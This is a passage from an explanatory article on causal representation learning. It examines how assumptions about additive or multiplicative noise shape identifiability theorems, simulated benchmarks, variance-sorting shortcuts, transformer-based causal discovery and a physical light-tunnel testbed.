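Liu and colleagues tested three of these models on brain scans of one person over 84 days. They treated the signals from six brain regions as the latent variables and each day as an environment, then mixed the signals with a random nonlinear function.

| Functions in the model | Correlation with true signals | Errors in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.965 | 5.0 |
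| Polynomial | 0.977 | 5.5 |
| Neural network | 0.981 | 4.75 |

More flexible functions improved the correlation slightly, but the linear model's graph had fewer errors than the polynomial model's when compared with known anatomical connections. Each graph score has a standard error or deviation of 0.2 to 0.3, so the neural network's small advantage over the linear model is weak evidence that its graph is more accurate.

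### What a noise assumption can replace

A noise assumption can replace interventions. Under general mixing, assuming linear causal functions and normal noise halves the number of hard interventions needed per variable. With unspecified soft changes, assuming normal additive noise makes the directions of the graph's edges recoverable, where otherwise only the undirected graph would be. With linear mixing and nonlinear causal functions, the same assumption makes part of the structure recoverable from a single dataset.

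But these theorems combine normal noise with incompatible assumptions about the functions. Buchholz and colleagues require linear functions, which make the log density quadratic. Welch and colleagues and Ng and colleagues require nonlinear functions, because in a linear model every second derivative of the log density is constant, so leaves can't be distinguished from other variables. A researcher therefore has to know whether the functions are linear, as well as that the noise is normal and additive. Slightly curved functions are difficult for both approaches, because they violate the linear theorem's assumption but leave the second derivatives nearly constant, which makes leaves hard to detect.

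Additivity also helps only if the method uses it. In *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) study whether hidden variables can be recovered by looking for a representation that predicts an observed outcome equally well under every intervention. The hidden variables have additive noise and cause the outcome, and the data include hard interventions that set all the hidden variables to arbitrary values.

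Training a model to predict the outcome is not enough to recover the hidden variables, because the prediction function can undo any invertible scrambling of them. Requiring the prediction function to be linear doesn't solve the problem. If the outcome depends only on Z₁, for example, the other variables can still be scrambled in any way. This result applies only to this training criterion. The theorems above avoid the problem by requiring the model to match the whole distribution of the data in each environment.

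### Checking an assumption about hidden noise

One objection to all these noise assumptions is that nobody can check them when the variables are hidden, because we have no residuals until we have assumed a model. When the variables are observed, we can test whether the residuals depend on the parents, as Hoyer and colleagues did for altitude and temperature.

For a single dataset with general mixing, a model with normal noise can fit practically any distribution of images, because a flexible enough function can turn independent normal variables into that distribution. Buchholz and colleagues count this as an advantage, since assuming normal noise doesn't limit what the model can represent. But it also means that a good fit is no evidence that the true causal variables are normal.

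With several datasets, we can test some consequences of the assumption. Suppose an intervention quadruples the variance of exercise in the hidden linear model. The log ratio of the image densities is then ⅜E² − log 2, whatever the mixing function, so in the observational data it must have the distribution of a squared normal variable, rescaled and shifted. If its estimated distribution has two peaks, for instance, either the model or the description of the intervention is wrong.

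Linear mixing also makes the assumption of normal additive noise testable. In the setting of Welch and colleagues, every graph has at least one leaf, so the log-density must have a constant second derivative along some direction in the data. If there is no such direction, the noise isn't both normal and additive. Squires and colleagues give a hypothesis test for consequences of their assumption that each intervention changes a single variable, and report that it reliably detects whether data fit the model.

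Methods that avoid noise assumptions have to assume more about interventions on latent variables. Welch and colleagues call such assumptions debatable, since a factor that we can manipulate directly is hardly hidden. However, a biologist who disables a gene often has independent evidence that the intervention is hard, and rarely has any about how noise enters a hidden mechanism.

The tests can reject a noise assumption, but passing them doesn't establish that the recovered variables are correct. If the interventions change only the noise, the spurious ICA solution predicts the same images as the true model, so it passes every test that the true model passes.

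## Additive noise in simulated benchmarks

Researchers have tested most of the theorems in the last section on simulated data, because they then know the hidden variables and can check whether a method recovers them. A simulation needs a rule for the noise, so researchers have to choose a noise form even if their theorems don't mention one. If additive noise is the default in causal representation learning, most of these simulations should use it.

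### The simulated systems

The table describes the simulated hidden variables in five papers. The second column gives the noise form that their theorems require.

| Paper | Noise in the theorems | Simulated functions | Simulated noise | Mixing | Hidden variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varici and colleagues | any | linear, or square root of a quadratic | additive, normal | linear, S-shaped (tanh) or rendered images | 5, or 6 for images |
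| von Kügelgen and colleagues, main text | any | linear | additive, normal | three-layer network | 2 |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, appendix | any | random networks | location-scale, normal | three-layer network | 3 |
| Welch and colleagues | additive, normal | nonlinear | additive, normal | linear | 4 |
| Ng and colleagues | additive or location-scale, normal | two-layer networks | additive, normal | two-layer network | 3 |
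| Liu and colleagues | additive or post-nonlinear, exponential family | sine, cosine, logarithm, exponential | additive, normal | three-layer network | 2 to 5 |

Every row has normal noise. All but one have additive noise, and none has purely multiplicative noise. Buchholz and colleagues also simulated systems with linear functions and normal noise, which their theorem requires.

The last three papers in the table assume additive noise in their theorems, so their simulations tell us little about the field's habits. The first two are more informative because their theorems allow any noise, and both start with linear functions and additive normal noise. This is consistent with additive noise being the default, but two papers are too few to establish that. There are also exceptions, such as the original Flow images, in which noise enters through gravity and multiplies the speed of the water.

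In the appendix experiment by von Kügelgen and colleagues, one hidden variable causes two others. Each effect equals ten times the output of one random network, plus normal noise multiplied by the output of another. They fixed the causal order in advance and supplied one intervention per variable, although their theorem requires two. In most of the 20 simulated systems, a model with the right intervention targets had the highest likelihood. The gap between right and wrong models was smaller than in their linear experiment, but that experiment also had fewer variables and a simpler model to fit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

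This simulation may be closer to multiplicative noise than intended. If the networks have no constant terms, as in the formula for the mixing function, both outputs are zero when the cause X is zero. Near zero, both are roughly proportional to X, so the effect is close to X × (10a + bN) for some constants a and b. This is a multiplicative model, except that the function of the cause passes through zero.

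The image experiment of Varici and colleagues isn't strictly additive either. Its hidden variables are the coordinates of three balls, and the researchers discarded every sample in which a coordinate fell outside [−1, 1]. Suppose Z₂ = Z₁ + N. If Z₁ is 0.9, a sample is kept only if N is at most 0.1, so the noise in the kept samples depends on the parent. Two independent causes of the same variable also become dependent, because samples in which both are large are rarely kept. Their method tolerates this because, within these bounds, discarding samples only multiplies the density by a constant, which doesn't change the score. It could mislead a method that tests for independence.

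With general mixing, some of these choices make no difference, because the mixing function can absorb an invertible distortion of each variable. Liu and colleagues note that their simulations therefore also test their post-nonlinear theorem. This argument doesn't apply to Welch and colleagues, because linear mixing can't absorb a nonlinear distortion. It also doesn't cover noise whose spread changes while its median stays the same, so a benchmark has to include that case separately.

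### Reasons that researchers give

Welch and colleagues offer the fullest defence of additive noise in simulated benchmarks. They describe nonlinear models with additive normal noise as flexible, identifiable when the variables are observed, and learnable without unusually large samples. They also say researchers often use these models for real systems such as gene regulatory networks.

A second reason comes from causal discovery. Montagna, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching*, compare 11 methods and use nonlinear functions with additive normal noise as the reference case. They call this model "vanilla" because its graph is identifiable and it meets the assumptions of most of the methods.

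Neither Varici and colleagues nor von Kügelgen and colleagues explain why they use additive noise when they describe their simulations. They do explain some other choices. When the observed data x are linear and normal, the score is simply −Θx, where Θ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, so Varici and colleagues can estimate the score directly from samples. Von Kügelgen and colleagues used only two observed variables so that they could compute exact likelihoods, and excluded coefficients between −2 and 2 to avoid systems that nearly violate faithfulness.

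Some choices in these benchmarks come from earlier papers. Varici and colleagues took their ball images from previous work, including that of Buchholz and colleagues, and used five hidden variables because that is the usual number in this literature. Liu and colleagues took their mixing network from papers on nonlinear independent component analysis.

Other advantages that people might cite apply to simulation in general. The true variables and graph are known whatever the noise form, and multiplying by a random number is as easy as adding one. Anyone who knows the true functions can also compute exact scores for normal location-scale noise. The main reasons to choose additive noise in particular are therefore to meet a theorem's conditions and to allow comparison with earlier work. Simulating data that meet a theorem's conditions is a reasonable way to test whether an algorithm works with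 finite data, but it can't show whether those conditions hold anywhere else.

The theorem of Liu and colleagues requires, for each variable, an environment in which its parents have no influence. Their simulations don't meet this condition, because every effect has a coefficient with an absolute value between 0.1 and 2. With 50 environments, the weakest coefficient would typically be about 0.14, which seems to be close enough to zero in practice. On images of three coloured objects, with coefficients drawn from the same range, the correlations between true and learned variables were 0.91, 0.89 and 0.95.

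The same paper shows why researchers keep using simulations. Liu and colleagues applied their method to recordings of seven people performing 15 kinds of task, such as talking on the phone. Nobody knows the true hidden variables of human motion, so the team changed each learned variable and looked at which joints moved. They found influences from the shoulder and elbow on the wrist. This is anatomically plausible, but it is much weaker evidence than a correlation with known variables, and it doesn't test whether the noise is additive.

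### How much the linear normal model flatters a method

The simple score formula makes a large difference to the results. Varici and colleagues drew random graphs over five variables with a 50% chance of an arrow between each pair, which gives five arrows per graph on average. They gave their algorithm one soft intervention per variable and 50,000 samples per environment. In the linear normal model with linear mixing, it made 0.1 to 0.2 errors on average in recovering which variables are ancestors of which.

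They then replaced the linear functions with the square root of a quadratic. The noise was still additive and normal, but the score no longer had a simple formula, so they used a general-purpose estimator. The average number of wrong arrows was about 0.1 with exact scores and about 6 with estimated ones. By this measure, the estimated graphs were worse than a graph with no arrows, which would have about 5 errors.

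A harder test combined these functions with nonlinear mixing and two hard interventions per variable. Exact scores again gave almost perfect results. With estimated scores, the average correlation between true and learned variables was 0.71 to 0.75, and the graphs had 5.0 to 5.5 errors. The nonlinear mixing was an easy kind because the simulation applied tanh to a linear mixture and the encoder began by undoing the tanh exactly, so it only had to learn a matrix.

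All three experiments used additive normal noise, so the good results in the first depended on combining that noise with linear functions. The drop Welch and colleagues saw when they switched from exact to estimated derivatives fits this pattern. Theorems about general mechanisms are easiest to illustrate on a model whose score we can write down, but a reader who sees only that illustration will overestimate how well the method works on other models.

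Results also vary between simulated systems of the same kind. On the ball images, Varici and colleagues estimated score differences with a classifier and obtained correlations of 0.98, 0.49, 0.65, 0.87 and 0.81 on five datasets. They note that earlier studies reported five runs on a single dataset, which can't reveal this variation.

### Variance grows along the arrows

Additive noise can also give away the causal order. The noise is independent of the parents, so the variance of a variable is the variance of f plus the variance of the noise. Take a chain with unit coefficients and unit noise variances:

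Z₁ = N₁, Z₂ = Z₁ + N₂, Z₃ = Z₂ + N₃

The variances are 1, 2 and 3, so anyone who sorts the variables by variance gets the causal order without using any causal reasoning. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) call this property varsortability in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*

Variance increases along the chain even when the coefficients are small. If every coefficient is a, the variances are 1, 1 + a², 1 + a² + a⁴ and so on. With a = 0.5 they are 1, 1.25 and 1.31. With small coefficients, the differences soon become too small to detect in a modest sample, and unequal noise variances can reverse the order. Large coefficients prevent both problems. If the absolute value of a is at least one and the effect has no other cause, the effect always varies more than its cause.

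Researchers often exclude small coefficients because weak effects are hard to detect, and this makes the leak worse. In the linear simulations of von Kügelgen and colleagues, the cause has variance 1 and the effect has a variance between 5 and 101, so sorting by variance would always put the cause first. Varici and colleagues draw coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5 in absolute value, and noise variances from the same range. When the cause has no parents and the effect has no other cause, integrating over these ranges shows that the effect has the larger variance about 96% of the time.

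Variances also reveal some of the causal order when the functions are nonlinear, though less than when they are linear. In simulations by Rolland and colleagues, sorting variables by variance made fewer than half as many ordering errors as a random order would have. It came close to CAM's accuracy, but not to SCORE's.

In real data, variance does not generally increase from cause to effect, because it depends on the units of measurement. Among weather stations, altitude in metres varies much more than average temperature in degrees, so sorting by variance would make temperature the cause of altitude. Measuring altitude in kilometres would reverse the order. In a simulation, the equations determine the scale of each variable, and an algorithm that relies on these scales will do worse on real data than its benchmark scores suggest.

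### What standardizing removes

Dividing each variable by its standard deviation makes every variance one, so sorting by variance is no better than guessing. But other traces of the simulation remain. In the unit chain, the correlation between the two variables joined by the kth arrow is √(k/(k + 1)), which gives 0.71, 0.82, 0.87 and so on. Standardizing does not change these correlations, which rise along the chain because noise makes up a smaller share of each successive variable's variance.

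Reisach and colleagues proposed a scale-free version of sorting in 2023. It uses R², the share of a variable's variance that a regression on all the other variables explains. For the three-variable chain, R² is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.67, so sorting puts Z₁ first but swaps the other two. The last variable has no child to help predict it, which lowers its R². In a unit chain of ten variables, sorting by R² misplaces only the last variable. It orders 40 of the 45 pairs correctly and 4 incorrectly, and the remaining pair ties.

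This is consistent with the result that a linear normal chain and its reverse are Markov equivalent. The reversed chain fits the data exactly, with different coefficients and noise variances. Sorting works only because the simulation's parameter distribution makes one of the two sets much more likely. An algorithm can exploit that regularity, whether or not it was designed to, but real systems may not have it.

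When the causal variables are hidden, sorting by variance is much less useful, because the method that learns the variables also sets their scale. Even knowing that every noise term has variance one does not help identify the causal direction. In the earlier model Y = 0.8X + N, the noise variance is 0.36, and dividing Y by 0.6 makes it one. Dividing X by 0.6 does the same in the reverse model, so both directions satisfy the condition after rescaling.

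R² doesn't depend on scale, so it could still leak the causal order when hidden variables are recovered up to shift and scale. In ball images, variance is another possible leak, because all coordinates are measured in pixels. Someone who located the balls could see which coordinates vary most, although discarding the samples outside the box reduces these differences. The main experiments in the five papers compare the proposed methods with exact scores, other learning methods or deliberately wrong models, but none includes sorting as a baseline. Adding one would take little work and would show how much of a recovered graph comes from the interventions and how much from the way the simulation drew its coefficients.

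### Breaking the assumptions on purpose

Montagna and colleagues (2023) designed their comparison to find out what happens when assumptions fail. They ran more than two million experiments on over 60,000 simulated datasets, with 5 to 50 observed variables and 100 or 1,000 samples. In the vanilla model, they drew the functions at random from a Gaussian process, which produces smooth curves, and the noise variances from between 0.5 and 1. They then changed one thing at a time:

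- hidden common causes for 10% or 20% of the pairs of variables
- measurement error, which makes up 17% to 44% of the recorded variance
- causal effects that cancel out
- samples that depend on the previous sample
- linear functions with non-normal noise
- a cube applied to each variable after the noise enters

Methods based on the score, such as SCORE, had surprisingly good false positive and false negative rates across these conditions, even though none of the 11 methods allows for measurement error and only one allows for hidden common causes. Seven of the methods, including SCORE, CAM and RESIT, were built for nonlinear additive noise. Most of these seven share a final step for deleting arrows, so differences between their results come mainly from how they order the variables.

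The list tests the form of the noise less thoroughly. In five of the six conditions, noise is still added to the causal mechanism. The sixth cubes the sum f + N, which a cube root would undo. Cubing also strengthens the variance signal. If f + N is roughly normal with mean zero and variance v, its cube has variance 15v³, so doubling v multiplies the variance of the cube by eight. None of the six conditions has location-scale or purely multiplicative noise.

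The study therefore doesn't show that methods for additive noise are robust to noise whose spread depends on the parents. Immer and colleagues found that one of them, RESIT, was not robust when they tested it on pairs with multiplicative noise. *TCD-Arena* (2026) varies the noise form but covers only observed variables, so it doesn't show how methods for hidden variables would respond.

### Networks trained on simulated causal models

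Simulated data matter even more when an algorithm learns from them. Ke and colleagues developed CSIvA, a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) that learns to predict a dataset's causal graph by training on simulated datasets with known graphs. Because such methods need no explicit assumption about the noise, some researchers hoped they could avoid the limits of identifiability.

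Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, tested this hope on pairs of variables. They trained CSIvA on 15,000 simulated datasets of 1,500 observations each and tested it on 1,500 new datasets. They trained each version three times and ran about a million tests. The error rate is the share of datasets where the network gets the causal direction wrong, so random guessing gives 0.5.

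In the experiments of Montagna and colleagues (2024), most of the networks had error rates close to zero when the test data came from the same class of models as the training data, similar to those of algorithms specialized for that class. They failed to generalize to kinds of function or noise distribution not seen in training, but training on a mixture of identifiable classes improved generalization significantly. The paper concludes that the training data act as a prior on the causal model, so the usual assumptions are still made, through the choice of simulations instead of the algorithm.

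In the earlier example of machine lifetimes, the true model is multiplicative, but an additive model fits perfectly in the wrong direction. A network that had learned perfectly from additive models alone would predict with full confidence that lifetime causes durability. If its training data also included multiplicative models, its prediction would depend on how often each class produces data like these. That frequency depends on how the researcher set up the simulation.

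Montagna and colleagues standardized all their data so that the network couldn't learn shortcuts from the variances. This works better for pairs of variables than for longer chains, because with two variables R² is the square of their correlation, which is the same for both, so sorting by R² can't find the direction. That leaves the shape of the distribution, which is the evidence used in the theorems on additive noise. The experiments cover only one network, only pairs, and only additive models with or without a cube applied afterwards, so they don't show how a network handles location-scale noise.

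### A light tunnel

Real data with known causes are rare, so some researchers build physical systems to produce them. Gamella and colleagues introduced a light tunnel with a controllable light source at one end, two polarizing filters on rotating frames, and sensors that measure the light at several positions. The builders know how the parts affect one another, so they know the true causal graph. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) uses the tunnel to test a causal discovery method on observed variables, with 10,000 observational samples and several smaller interventional datasets.

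*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) adapts the idea to hidden variables. The hidden variables are five control inputs, three for colour and two for filter angles, and the observed data are camera images and sensor readings. The optics and camera provide a real mixing function with sensor noise, so the same inputs don't always produce the same output. The paper also replaces the tunnel with a deterministic simulator that takes the same inputs, to see how much these physical details matter.

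This design separates the two kinds of noise described in the first section. The tunnel provides real measurement noise, but the experimenters choose the inputs, so any causal relations among them are synthetic. They acknowledge that the tunnel can't show whether assumptions about the causal structure hold in the real world. Passing would have shown that a method can handle real optics, but a method that failed might have done so for reasons unrelated to how the causal noise enters.

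We could still use the sensor readings in such a tunnel to study noise forms if we treated them as effects rather than measurements. The second filter passes a fraction of the light equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the filters. If the lamp's brightness fluctuated randomly by 1%, bright and dim readings would both fluctuate by 1%, which is multiplicative noise. The sensor's electronic noise would have about the same size at every brightness, which is additive. If both kinds were normal and independent, the reading would follow a location-scale model. A researcher could hold the inputs fixed at several settings, record many readings at each and plot the spread against the average.
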